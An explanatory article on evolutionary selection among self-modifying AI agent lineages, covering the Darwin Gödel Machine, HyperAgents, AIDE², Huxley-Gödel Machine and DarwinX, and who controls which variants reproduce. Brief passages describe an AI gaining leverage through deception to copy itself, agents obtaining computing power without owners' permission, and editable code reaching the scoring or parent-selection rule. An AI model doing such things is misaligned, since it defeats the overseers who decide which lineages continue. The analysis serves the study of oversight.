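# Selection among lineages of self-modifying AI agents, and who decides which survive

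## What makes a series of AI agents an evolving lineage

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, called the scaffold or, in many papers, the harness. The scaffold sends the model's text output to other programs, feeds the results back, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Because a scaffold is a computer program, an agent that can edit programs can edit its own scaffold, and in recent years researchers have built systems in which agents do this over many rounds. The researchers, or a procedure they have written, test each altered agent, discard some, and let others make further versions. Biologists and computer scientists have begun to study such systems as a case of evolution.

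### The parts of an agent that can change

The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine how it continues a text, and the largest models have many billions of them. Changing them takes further training, which is expensive. The scaffold is cheaper to change. It contains prompts (standing instructions the model receives with each task), tools (programs the model can call, such as a file editor), memory (notes the agent stores during one task and reads in another) and control flow (rules for what happens in what order, such as that the agent must run the tests before handing in its code).

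In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) define a coding agent as a code repository plus a pretrained model with frozen weights. The agents edit only the repository, and the researchers left retraining the model to future work because of its cost. Other systems could pass on more than code. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) list prompts, memories, adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model), tools, code and policies among the things that can persist and be inherited.

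Self-modification is any change that an agent makes to its own scaffold, memory, training or weights. An agent that rewrites one of its prompts and carries on working is still one individual, changed roughly as a person is by learning. Evolution also needs a population of coexisting versions that can leave different numbers of descendants. Each version is a variant, and a variant together with all its descendants is a lineage. Rana and Singh want safety assessments to address the question "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable a model is.

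### Variation, heredity and differences in reproduction

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the usual statement of what evolution by selection requires in *The Units of Selection* (1970). He reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to future generations. While all three hold, the population will evolve.

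Any correlation between parent and offspring counts as inheritance, whether or not genes produce it, and Lewontin named cultural inheritance as one source. Selection also doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

An invented example shows how a self-editing coding agent can meet the conditions. Agent A's editing tool can only replace whole files. The operator runs A twice, each time giving it its own code, a log of the tasks it failed, and an instruction to write an improved version. One run produces agent B, whose editor can replace single lines. The other produces agent C, which keeps the old editor but runs a program's tests before handing in its work. The operator tries all three on 100 programming tasks. A solves 20, B solves 30 and C solves 22. The operator can pay for four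 more rewriting runs, and gives three to B, one to C and none to A.

The agents vary in their editors and testing routine. Heredity comes from copying, since each of B's three descendants starts as a complete copy of B's code and so has the line editor unless the new edit happens to remove it. The agents also differ in reproduction, leaving three descendants, one or none. Half of the first generation, B but not C, had the line editor. If copying preserves it, three quarters of the next generation have it. If the operator keeps granting three times as many descendants to each agent with the line editor as to each agent without it, the ratio of agents with it to agents without it becomes nine to one a generation later and then twenty-seven to one.

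The operator measures how many tasks each agent solves, so that number is the selection criterion. The selection rule is the procedure for turning these measurements into decisions, here three runs for the best agent and one for the runner-up.

Lewontin restated the principles in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* compares this version, in which offspring inherit traits, with the earlier one, in which they inherit reproductive success itself. The difference matters in practice for agents because if the operator replaces the 100 programming tasks with 100 questions about law, B's descendants still inherit the line editor but may no longer inherit B's advantage.

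Philosophers have also found cases that the principles handle badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a population can evolve even when two types leave the same number of offspring, if one reproduces twice as fast. An agent that finishes its rewrite in one hour would outgrow an equally prolific agent that needs two. Another difficulty, raised by the philosopher Samir Okasha, is that the parents with many offspring may not be the ones whose offspring resemble them. If B gets three descendants that each delete the line editor, while a less favoured agent passes the same editor on to its only descendant, success and inheritance are both present, but the trait need not spread. The parents' scores are therefore not enough to tell whether a trait is spreading, and one has to trace it through the descendants.

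Some changes end a lineage. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* draws on the mathematician John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, which has core parts that do the copying and can carry an extra part with some other function. Damage to the core leaves the machine unable to reproduce, while a change confined to the extra part passes to its offspring. In a coding agent these parts overlap, because the agent uses the same editing tools for its tasks and for writing its successor. A faulty edit to those tools can leave it unable to do either.

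### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

Changes in a lineage of agents are designed. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, contrasts them with DNA mutations, which are small, random and approximately reversible. An agent's model can read a record of what went wrong and write a change to fix it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, stresses that an agent can also pass on what it learned while working. Its descendants can receive its memory files, whereas puppies do not genetically inherit the tricks their parents learned.

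Design in this sense does not guarantee improvement. Zhang and colleagues point out that a testing tool built for one setup may confuse a coding agent in another. Design also does not have to imply intention. Harris treats the successor that a program writes as a mechanical product of that program and the computer it runs on.

A lineage can also change greatly in a single generation. Harris expects that advanced AI systems may design descendants that have little in common with their parents. They would have many programs to choose from, since Harris puts the number that fit into one terabyte at about 7 followed by 2.4 trillion zeros, though almost all of them would crash or do nothing useful. Harris pictures a tree that branches without end, where a lineage practically never returns to an earlier program. In a simple model of biological evolution, by contrast, mutations lead back and forth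 among a limited set of types, and the population settles into a stable mixture. Agents with frozen weights are a milder case, since parent and descendant share the same model and differ only in the code around it, but a single edit to that code can still replace the agent's whole procedure.

The difference from biological organisms that matters most for control is that agents reproduce on computers, which have owners. A bacterium takes what it needs from its surroundings, but a new variant of an agent can't reproduce unless someone runs it. In Harris's model, therefore, the programs determine which descendants they propose, which humans cannot choose for them, and humans determine which of those descendants receive computing power. Harris limits the claim about human control of computing power to the present, and it would fail for an agent that could obtain computing power without the permission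 of whoever owns it.

### Fitness and usefulness

Biologists use "fitness" to mean success in leaving descendants, which is narrower than the everyday sense of strength or health. This invites the complaint that "the fittest survive" is an empty phrase because it is true by definition. The common reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, is to treat fitness as a tendency, much as fragility is a tendency to break. A fit organism may have bad luck and leave no offspring, just as a fragile glass may never break.

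For AI agents, a variant's fitness is the number of descendants it gets or, in Harris's version, the amount of computing power those descendants receive. Fitness can depend on scores on set tasks or on the judgment of people who talk with the agent or examine its output. The theory works the same way in both cases.

Fitness therefore depends on the surroundings as much as on the variant. Lewontin cites an experiment in which Spiegelman and colleagues copied RNA molecules in a test tube. When they added a substance that hinders copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. At those rates, starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary RNA by about 1,450 to 1 after 41 minutes with the substance, but would gain no lead without it. Since the molecules are the same in both cases,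 the experimenter's choice of what to add determines whether the mutant is fitter.

An agent's fitness is different from its usefulness. If agent C writes clear code that other programmers can easily maintain, while B writes tangled code that happens to pass the tests, an employer might well prefer C. But only solved tasks count under the operator's rule, so B has three times C's fitness. An operator can bring fitness closer to usefulness by measuring more of what people value, but the two remain different, and selection acts on fitness.

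### Breeders and ecosystems

Darwin explained natural selection by comparing it to the way breeders choose which pigeons or cattle reproduce. People can also choose which AI agents reproduce. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 article by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, builds on this point by distinguishing two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, humans set the selection criterion and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, variants reproduce in an open environment where no one sets the criterion, and those that are copied more often become more common.

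The operator in the example above is plainly a breeder. Many real arrangements could be harder to place, because the definition combines control over the selection criterion with control over reproduction, and it is possible to have one without the other. A company might choose the test carefully but give its agents a cloud account with which they can start copies of themselves. It would then set the criterion without fully controlling reproduction. Or thousands of programmers might each copy whichever agent scaffold they like from a public website. A human would then approve every copy, but nobody would have chosen a standard for the whole population. Rana and Singh count user engagement and market performance as selection pressures alongside benchmarks, and they warn that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem will be difficult to govern until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

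A system can also move from one scenario towards the other. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe a possible path in which an AI system gains leverage over people by deceiving them, that leverage expands what it can do, and it becomes able to copy itself with heritable variation. They and the philosopher Maarten Boudry disagree about how close that danger is, but they share the underlying distinction. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry holds that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

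### From proof to testing

The idea of machines that design their successors predates these systems. The mathematician Irving John Good wrote in 1959 that a sufficiently good machine could start "designing an even better machine". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that this machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this passage in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

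Good gave no procedure for checking that a new machine is better. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a strict one. A Gödel machine starts with one program for dealing with its environment and another that searches for mathematical proofs. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the code and a proof that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

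A machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that making the present rewrite is also better than waiting. From this, Schmidhuber derives that every change the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms, its resources and its initial way of searching for proofs.

Schmidhuber's machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, must pass over every improvement that it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may have to reject some good rewrites even with unlimited computing power. With limited time and memory, it must reject many more. An agent built on a language model faces a more basic obstacle, because no one has axioms from which to derive how the model will behave with a new prompt or tool. Zhang and colleagues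 consider such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. Their system makes the change first and then measures the result on a set of programming tasks.

Using test scores instead of proofs introduces selection. A Gödel machine needs no population, because once it proves that a change is an improvement, the new code can replace the old. A test score is weaker evidence, since it covers only the tasks in the test. A search that always continues from the best-scoring version so far can also get stuck when no further small change improves that version. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep earlier variants in an archive, from which later parents come. Because the budget is limited, something has to determine which of these variants reproduce.

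Lineages can evolve without the intelligence explosion Good described. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that studies do not yet establish reliably accelerating improvement. Selection still shapes a lineage that evolves at a steady pace or gets worse by every standard except the test.

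In the Gödel machine, the person who writes the utility function decides what counts as better. For tested agents, whoever writes the benchmark, appoints the judges or pays for the computers decides. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses the observation that every improvement loop relies on some signal to stand in for human judgment. Someone has to choose that signal, and as long as people also control the computers, whoever sets the test decides which lineages continue. It remains unclear how far that choice steers what evolves, and what would entitle anyone to make it.

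## How an agent produces and keeps modified descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2025, produces modified coding agents in a loop. A program picks a parent from an archive of agents, a language model diagnoses one of the parent's failures, and the parent edits a copy of its own code. The program then tests the child and either keeps or discards it. Later systems gave agents control over more of this loop, but people have so far kept control of most of the steps that determine which variants reproduce.

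### One round of the loop

A run begins with a single, deliberately simple coding agent. It has a frozen language model, a tool that runs commands on the computer, and a tool that can only show or replace whole files. The researchers test this agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, and place it in the archive with its score.

In each round the program draws a parent from the archive at random, with odds that favour high scorers and agents with few children. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses the parent. It receives the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the parent's attempted solution, and the hidden tests the solution should have passed. The researchers prompt o1 to propose one improvement that would help with any software project, written as a feature request an engineer could carry out.

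Because o1 is shown the hidden tests, the answers could end up hard-coded in the child. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this. They also used the prompt to steer the changes in smaller ways, for instance by warning against tools that work with only one project and loops that might never end. They therefore influenced which variations arose as well as which survived.

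The parent receives the feature request as an ordinary programming task, except that it edits a copy of its own code, and this edited copy becomes the child.

Testing comes in stages because it is expensive. Running one agent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench, the main benchmark, cost about $350. A child first gets ten tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the two best in the archive gets another 140 for a more precise score.

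To enter the archive, a child has to run and still be able to edit a codebase. It doesn't have to outperform its parent, and once in the archive it stays there. Weak variants therefore survive, though they may never produce children of their own. In the SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 children qualified for the archive, and the program discarded the other 39.

### The odds of becoming a parent

The program gives every agent in the archive a weight, which depends on the share of tasks it has solved (its score, between 0 and 1) and on how many of its children can still edit code:

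weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

The probability of choosing an agent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Agents with a perfect score are excluded from the draw.

The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. It equals 0.5 for an agent that solves half its tasks, about 0.05 for one that solves 20%, and about 0.95 for one that solves 80%. The second factor falls to a half with the first working child and to a third with the second. Zhang and colleagues describe the odds as roughly proportional to performance, but the curve is steeper than that over their agents' range of scores. An agent at 50% has two and a half times the score of an agent at 20%, but more than ten times the weight if neither has children.

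Suppose the archive holds two agents. P solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, while Q solves 40% and has none. P's weight is 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10, and Q's is 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so the program picks Q about 73% of the time, even though P is the better coder. Once Q has two working children, P becomes the more likely choice. If neither agent had children, P would be almost twice as likely to be picked as Q, but a single working child would make P slightly less likely to be picked than Q.

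The larger an agent's lead in score, the more working children it must have before the program favors a childless agent with a lower score. An agent at 50% would need ten before the program favored a childless agent at 20%.

The formula counts only working children, so a parent that keeps producing broken ones loses no weight. It also ignores how good the working children are, whereas some later systems judge a parent by how well its descendants perform. Because no weight is ever zero, a lineage that has produced nothing for fifty rounds can still start producing again.

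### What 80 rounds produced

SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot, the second benchmark, covers several programming languages, and most of its tasks require a solution in a single file. A run of 80 rounds on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

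The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on the SWE-bench tasks used in the run. On Polyglot it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not easier in general. The gain on the full benchmark was most likely smaller because picking the best of many variants by their results on 50 tasks favors variants that were lucky or happened to suit those tasks.

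The absolute scores are now out of date, since the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and o3-mini, from January 2025. The kinds of change that survived are of more lasting interest. Descendants gained an editing tool that could show selected lines and replace a single piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task, drew on earlier attempts, and had a language model pick the best result.

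In the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, one new member scored below its parent in round 4 and another did in round 56. A rule that discarded every child worse than its parent would have ended that line in round 4.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the starting agent writes every child by editing the parent's code, so improvements to the agents never improve the editing. The other has no archive, and the newest working agent always becomes the next parent, regardless of how well it performs.

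| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) | Children still able to edit code (SWE-bench) | Cost of a SWE-bench run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% | about $22,000 |
| Starting agent writes every child | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% | about $10,000 |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% | about $10,000 |

The archive clearly helped on Polyglot, where a version that always modified the newest agent instead made no progress. On SWE-bench, a version whose editor never improved gained 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so most of the progress didn't depend on agents becoming better at changing agents. The full system also cost about twice as much to run, which may explain some of its lead. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, and its scores averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

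The improvements to the scaffold partly carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used in the run, the starting scaffold solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. On Polyglot, the evolved scaffold kept little of its advantage when the model was swapped, scoring 33.3% against the original's 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36.8% against 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A scaffold can evidently adapt to one model's weaknesses in ways that do little to improve another model's results.

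### The parts that the agents could not edit

In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) define the "improver" as the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the evolving agents only applied changes, by writing the code. A separate model with a fixed prompt proposed each change, the benchmark evaluated the result, and the researchers' program managed the archive and chose the parents. The language models were frozen, and the agents worked under time limits in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

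A variant could raise its chance of reproducing by solving more tasks, but it could not change what counted as solving a task or how the program calculated that chance from its score. The researchers did not make the archive or the rule for choosing parents editable, and left that to future work.

This arrangement also relies on the agents' task being programming. Creating a child is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at SWE-bench should also get better at creating children. If the benchmark tested poetry instead, the agents that wrote the best poems would be selected as parents, and there would be no reason to expect them to be good at changing code.

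Agents can get better at their tasks without getting better at producing improved successors. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) proposes a swap test to determine whether this second ability has improved. An earlier and a later improver start from the same agent with the same budget, and each produces successors, which the experimenters compare on tasks that were not used for selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine's frozen-editor comparison shows that letting the editor change helped over a whole run, but it does not meet this standard because the editors and the agents they edit change together over 80 rounds.

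Chen and colleagues read 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed that their improver had got better, but only four of the 26 ran a swap test, which compares an earlier improver with a later one, giving both the same starting point and budget. Only 22% of the 90 studies checked the results of two or more reruns of the whole loop.

Some newer designs build a comparison of this kind into the loop. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a language model writes rules for a robot agent by following a two-part prompt. The first part is fixed and contains the data, the output format and certain protected constraints. The second explains how to analyse failures and write rules. The system can rewrite this second part but cannot change the evaluator. Each rewritten method gets two short trial runs from the same starting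 scaffold, and its results are compared with those of the current method.

### HyperAgents

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, HyperAgents, that keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive but removes the fixed diagnosis step. Each agent in the archive is a single program containing a task agent, which solves the benchmark tasks, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code. The meta agent starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code, along with access to earlier variants, their results and the number of rounds left.

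The meta agent can change prompts, tools, memory, error handling, and the number and order of language model calls. It cannot change the evaluator, the tasks, the model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say they set these limits for safety, to prevent cheating on the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. Their formula for choosing parents is nearly the same as before. The main difference is that the midpoint of the curve, previously fixed at 50%, now follows the average score of the three best agents, so the standard rises as the population improves.

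HyperAgents, which has no diagnosis step designed for coding, did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot. It did much better on other tasks, including predicting whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers and designing the reward signals used to train a simulated four-legged robot. Its median score on test tasks rose from 0.0 to 0.71 for paper review and from 0.06 to 0.37 for the robot. The unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine scored a median of 0.0 on both. When the researchers rewrote its diagnosis step by hand for each task, it reached 0.59 and 0.35, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. An editable meta agent thus replaced some human engineering, but five runs did not show that it does better than the engineers.

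Several meta agents began keeping records without being asked to. They built tools to track scores across generations and left notes in files for later generations, so descendants inherited their ancestors' conclusions as well as their code. In one run, an agent noted that a variant accepted 94% of papers and that its accuracy had dropped to 52%. The agent attributed this to overcorrection in the previous generation's changes and wrote stricter criteria for rejection.

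The best evidence that the agents had become better at making improvements comes from an experiment close to a swap test. The researchers froze meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, then gave them 50 rounds to produce agents for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. Starting from the original task agent, the evolved meta agents reached a median accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.0 for the original meta agent. When the researchers transferred only the evolved task agent and kept the original meta agent, the gain was 0.10. The transferable improvement was therefore mostly in the meta agent, the part that writes changes.

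Two features of this experiment may exaggerate the contrast. The original task agent scored zero because it did not put its answers in the required format, so part of the jump came from fixing the format, which is little evidence of skill at grading. The budgets also matched only in the number of rounds, and an evolved meta agent could make more model calls per round.

A longer experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers let every editable part keep changing for 200 rounds on the grading task, lineages that started from evolved agents reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved agents started ahead, but with enough rounds the others nearly caught up, and progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues say the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

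In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) added a third editable part to HyperAgents, a predictor that forecasts how a proposed edit will affect each task. If the child's predicted score is lower than its parent's score, the meta agent revises the edit once before the test. On 166 coding tasks not used during evolution, this version improved on the starting agent by a median of 13.25 percentage points, compared with 5.42 for ordinary HyperAgents.

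The predictor also uses computing power. On a measure that rewards finding strong agents early, the system with the predictor led by 46% when both systems ran for the same number of generations, but by only about 11% when they processed the same amount of text. Xie and colleagues kept the fixed rule for choosing parents, and they designed the test that a new predictor must pass to replace the old one. Their result shows that better edits can make lineages improve faster even when the rule for choosing parents stays the same.

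### AIDE²

Weco AI's AIDE² produces research agents, which repeatedly edit code to raise a measurable score, such as the accuracy of a model that the code trains. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a set of tasks under a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code.

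In this system the outer agent wrote each new version, starting from the best one so far, whereas in the other two systems the variants write their own descendants. The outer agent never changed in the main run. It was a product Weco's engineers had developed over two years, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents under selection ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

The selection rule was also fixed. An agent could see a public score while working on a task, but its survival depended on a private grade computed from data it never saw. A rewrite replaced the current best agent only if its private grade was higher. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so selecting on that score would have led to different survivors.

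Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the engineers' agent. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. On four benchmarks not used for selection, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent, including on a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the selection tasks.

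Selection also changed a trait it did not measure. When the researchers had the agents speed up small programs called kernels, 55% of the starting agent's kernels looked fast in an isolated test but lost most of their advantage, or crashed, in a real training run. The figure for the final agent was 32%.

The final agent is hard to interpret, and Srikanth and colleagues cannot tell which of its components matter. At least one component, a penalty on suspiciously high scores when the agent picks its final answer, has no effect. It doesn't change the ranking of the candidates, and when the researchers replayed it over past runs, it had never changed a choice. A lineage can keep a useless component as long as the rewrite that contains it scores well overall.

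An agent selected for doing research was about as good at improving research agents as the engineers' agent that had produced it, but it has not been shown to be better. Srikanth and colleagues put the best agent from the first 50 steps in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent. Both started from the same research agent and had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The evolved agent got near its final grade after about 20 steps, while the engineers' agent took about 40, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. More runs would have cost too much.

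### When agents reach the evaluation or the selection rule

An agent's editable code can affect parts of the system that are meant to be fixed. In AIDE², the scoring script for one task had a fault that made it crash on all test cases if a single one failed. The final agent's code contains a small patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation when it might have exploited it. But this also means that editable code affected the scoring, which the design places on the fixed side. A patch that inflated the score might have got through in the same way.

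In one side experiment, *Hyperagents* replaced the hand-written rule for choosing parents with random choice and let the agents rewrite the new rule, while keeping the evaluation fixed. In each round, the rule in the newest agent's code picked the parents for the whole archive, so one variant's code determined which of the others reproduced.

Within a few rounds, the agents in all five runs had replaced random choice of parents with a standard search technique that adds a bonus to the scores of rarely tried candidates. Later versions also explored more when progress stalled. Averaged over paper review and robotics, the best agents scored 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the agents' rule, and 0.53 with the researchers' rule. Zhang and colleagues found none of these differences statistically significant, so the experiment shows that agents can choose parents without wrecking the search, but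 does not yet show whether they choose better or worse than people do.

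## How the choice of parents changes which lineages continue

The Darwin Gödel Machine favors parents with high scores, on the assumption that agents that solve more tasks will also have better descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found this assumption unreliable. Some high-scoring agents had descendants that made no progress, while some lower-scoring ones had descendants that made more. A program that picks parents by score can therefore neglect the lineages with the most potential. Other rules would keep different lineages from the same archive, and researchers proposed several in 2026.

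### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang and colleagues call a lineage a "clade", a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley. They define an agent's clade metaproductivity as the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to have when the budget runs out:

clade metaproductivity of a = expected value of the highest score in a's clade at the end of the run

The value depends on the search rule as well as on the agent, because a lineage that never gets another rewriting run can't produce new agents. Wang and colleagues prove that knowing this value exactly would be enough to reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget, and that every self-modification uses one unit of it.

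Nobody has perfect knowledge of it, so the program uses an estimate:

estimate for a = tests passed by all members of a's clade / tests taken by all members of a's clade

Suppose an agent passed 4 of 10 tests, and its two children passed 6 of 10 and 14 of 20. The clade, meaning the agent and its descendants, passed 24 of 40, so the agent's estimate is 60%. It ranks above an unrelated, childless agent that passed 5 of 10, even though the childless agent is the better coder.

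The program chooses each parent by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each agent from a Beta distribution, a curve over the values between 0 and 1 that centers near the clade's pass rate and narrows as test results accumulate. The agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. An agent with few results has a wide curve, so it is sometimes chosen despite a mediocre record. The program also narrows all the curves as the budget runs down, which shifts the search from exploring to choosing the agents with the best records.

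The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to test in the same way, but it counts only the agent's own passes and failures. It assigns one task at a time instead of the Darwin Gödel Machine's batches, so a child that keeps failing uses up fewer tests. It rewrites an agent to create a new one only if the number of agents is no larger than the number of tests so far raised to the power 0.6. Otherwise, it runs another test. This rule allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800. At the end, it returns the agent with the highest score on a cautious estimate, so an agent that passed three of three tests doesn't beat one that passed 45 of 60.

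Wang and colleagues compared this method with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which always modifies the best agent so far. Each method was limited to 800 tests. The starting agent scored 40% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, and 20.3% on Polyglot. The correlations in the table measure how well the number that guides each method predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none.

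| Method | Correlation, SWE-bench | Correlation, Polyglot | Final score and CPU-hours, SWE-bench | Final score and CPU-hours, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 | 56.7%, 517 | 30.5%, 347 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 | 53.3%, 1,231 | 27.1%, 2,385 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.444 | 0.274 | 50.0%, repeated errors | 25.4%, 572 |

Wang and colleagues left the agent itself and the branch with its best descendant out of the clade estimate, so that the estimate would not contain part of the result it was being checked against. The correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without that weighting, the lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine shrinks on SWE-bench (0.512 against 0.406) but grows on Polyglot (0.873 against 0.357). The check is also partly circular, because a lineage that the rule favors gets more members, and the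 best of many members tends to score higher than the best of a few.

The final scores on SWE-bench differ by only two tasks out of 60. The savings in computing time are much larger, but they come partly from running tests and rewrites in parallel, which is unrelated to the choice of parents. In a longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the best agent's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Its score also rose from 34.8% to 40.1% on tasks from a related benchmark that were not used during the run.

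*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence for the mismatch. The researchers took four pools of existing agents and had the agents in each pool produce children by a common procedure. In every pool, the children with the largest average improvement came from a parent other than the highest scorer. This may be partly because high scorers have less room to improve.

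### Limits on what a child may lose

A total score can rise while an agent gets worse at tasks it used to solve. *Beneath the Surface* compared sixteen evolved agents with their starting agents, giving each agent eight attempts at every task. Every evolved agent solved some tasks that its starting agent never had, but no longer solved some that its starting agent had. In one case the average success rate rose by 5.2 percentage points, even though the evolved agent failed all eight attempts at ten tasks that its starting agent had solved at least once.

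In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) at the software company Salesforce designed a selection rule to address this problem. Each child receives a small addition to its parent's scaffold, aimed at a task the parent fails or solves unreliably. The addition draws on logs of failed runs, a stronger solver's successful run, or a comparison of the agent's own passes and failures at the same task. The program then runs the child several times on each task and compares its success rates with the parent's. A child qualifies if its net gain, the sum of all the changes, is above zero and its regression, the sum of the drops alone, stays within a set tolerance.

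Suppose a parent solves task 1 in all three runs and task 2 in none, while its child solves each task in two runs out of three. The child gains two thirds on task 2 and regresses by one third on task 1, for a net gain of one third. A regression tolerance of 0.5 would admit the child, but a tolerance of 0.2 would reject it even though its total is higher than its parent's.

Repeated runs are necessary because the same agent gets different results each time. *DarwinX* cites measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues in which an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified moved by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, often as much as a single accepted edit adds. A language model therefore reviews the evidence for each child, and the program tests a promoted child again before letting it influence the search. Among the confirmed variants, the program usually picks the one whose line of ancestors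 has accumulated the largest total gain. It can't compare scores directly because it tests variants on different subsets of tasks.

The archive also keeps variants that lose overall, since one of them may be the only variant that solves some task. The program can merge the edits of variants that solve different tasks into one child. It keeps the child only if the child solves every task that any of its parents solved. Zhang and colleagues do not make it entirely clear which losing variants can contribute edits. They write in one place that variants that fail a task that a parent solved pass on only written lessons, and in another that archived specialists supply edits for merging.

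Salesforce's agent Monet improved from 75.5% to 83.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Both versions used the model GPT-5.5, but the original ran at the default effort setting and the evolved version at a higher one, which may account for some of the gain. Of the 88 tasks with results for both versions, 36 improved and 9 got worse, so the rule limited losses but did not prevent all of them.

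The evidence for merging is weaker. On 41 tasks from the TerminalWorld benchmark that were not used in selection, the original agent solved 25, four specialists solved 24, 25, 26 and 27, and the merged agent solved 28. Its three-task lead over the original could easily be chance. The largest improvement came on WebArena-Infinity, a set of web browser tasks, where the score rose from 43.5% to 93.0%. The program tried several merges there but rejected them all, so none of that gain came from merging. Zhang and colleagues say merging still needs its own controlled test.

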